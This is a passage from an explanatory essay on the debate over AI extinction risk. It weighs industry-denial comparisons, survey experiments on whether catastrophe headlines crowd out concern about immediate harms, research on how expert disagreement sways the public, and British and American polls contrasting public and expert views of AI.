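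The old industries also hid what their own scientists had found. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) checked the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 and found that 63–83% of them were accurate, while the company publicly cast doubt on such models. At AI companies, many insiders say publicly that the danger is real. Williamson reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Turner's comparison would hold only if an AI company had good evidence of the danger while telling the public there was none. Some company may be doing this. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its AI was advancing, which is a reason to keep checking, though the finding concerns the speed of progress and not the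 risk of extinction.

Turner accused only part of the industry, and his accusation does not apply to everyone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction. Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan are academics who have published their reasons. Marcus, unlike a tobacco lobbyist, wants more regulation.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics often object that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how much people worried about each kind of risk.

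People worried much more about immediate harms from AI than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. So worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make people forget about biased software. It doesn't show whether months of such headlines would, and it is weak evidence about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and Parliament has limited time, so the medicines regulator's call for better rules on AI in surgeries may have received less attention in September because of Coxon, even if no reader became less worried about faulty scans.

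### What people do with expert disagreement

Most experiments on how expert opinion affects the public have dealt with other subjects, chiefly climate change. In a study of 10,527 participants in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected many people's impression that scientists were divided and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not increase support for public action.

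In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy.

People also find it hard to ignore a quotation. Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who did were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were split, even though they had also seen the numbers.

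If people respond in the same way to AI, a short denial from the president of the Royal Society could weaken support for precautions more than the evidence justifies, and a short warning from a Nobel laureate could strengthen it too much. Campaigners cannot copy the message that 97% of climate scientists agree, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus. An accurate message would be that about half of the researchers in one survey put the risk at 10% or more and that most of those invited did not reply, but this would probably not have the same effect.

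### The public and the experts

The public is much gloomier about AI than the people who work on it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the most detailed comparison in April 2025. Between August and October 2024, it had surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences.

| Pew's finding | Public | AI experts |
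|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Worried that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The two groups differ widely on whether AI will do good, but their views on regulation are almost identical. An expert can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to do more to regulate it. Pew ran the survey two years before Coxon resigned, so the figures may have changed considerably.

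The British public is also less positive about AI than researchers are. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered a survey led by Cian O'Donovan of University College London (2025). Just over half thought AI had more benefits than risks, compared with about one in eight members of the public.

Unlike these questions, a YouGov poll in June 2025 asked Americans directly about extinction. About four in ten were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The question gave no date, and people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so the answers don't show how many people think the danger will come in their lifetime.

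A poll can also overstate how popular a ban would be in practice. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults about AI for ControlAI. It found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% would outlaw developing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI chose the subject, and people may like a ban less once they hear that it might mean fewer new medicines or lost jobs. Still, the result is awkward for a government that opposes Sobel's bill, and for executives who want the public to leave safety to them. Only 9% of respondents trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.
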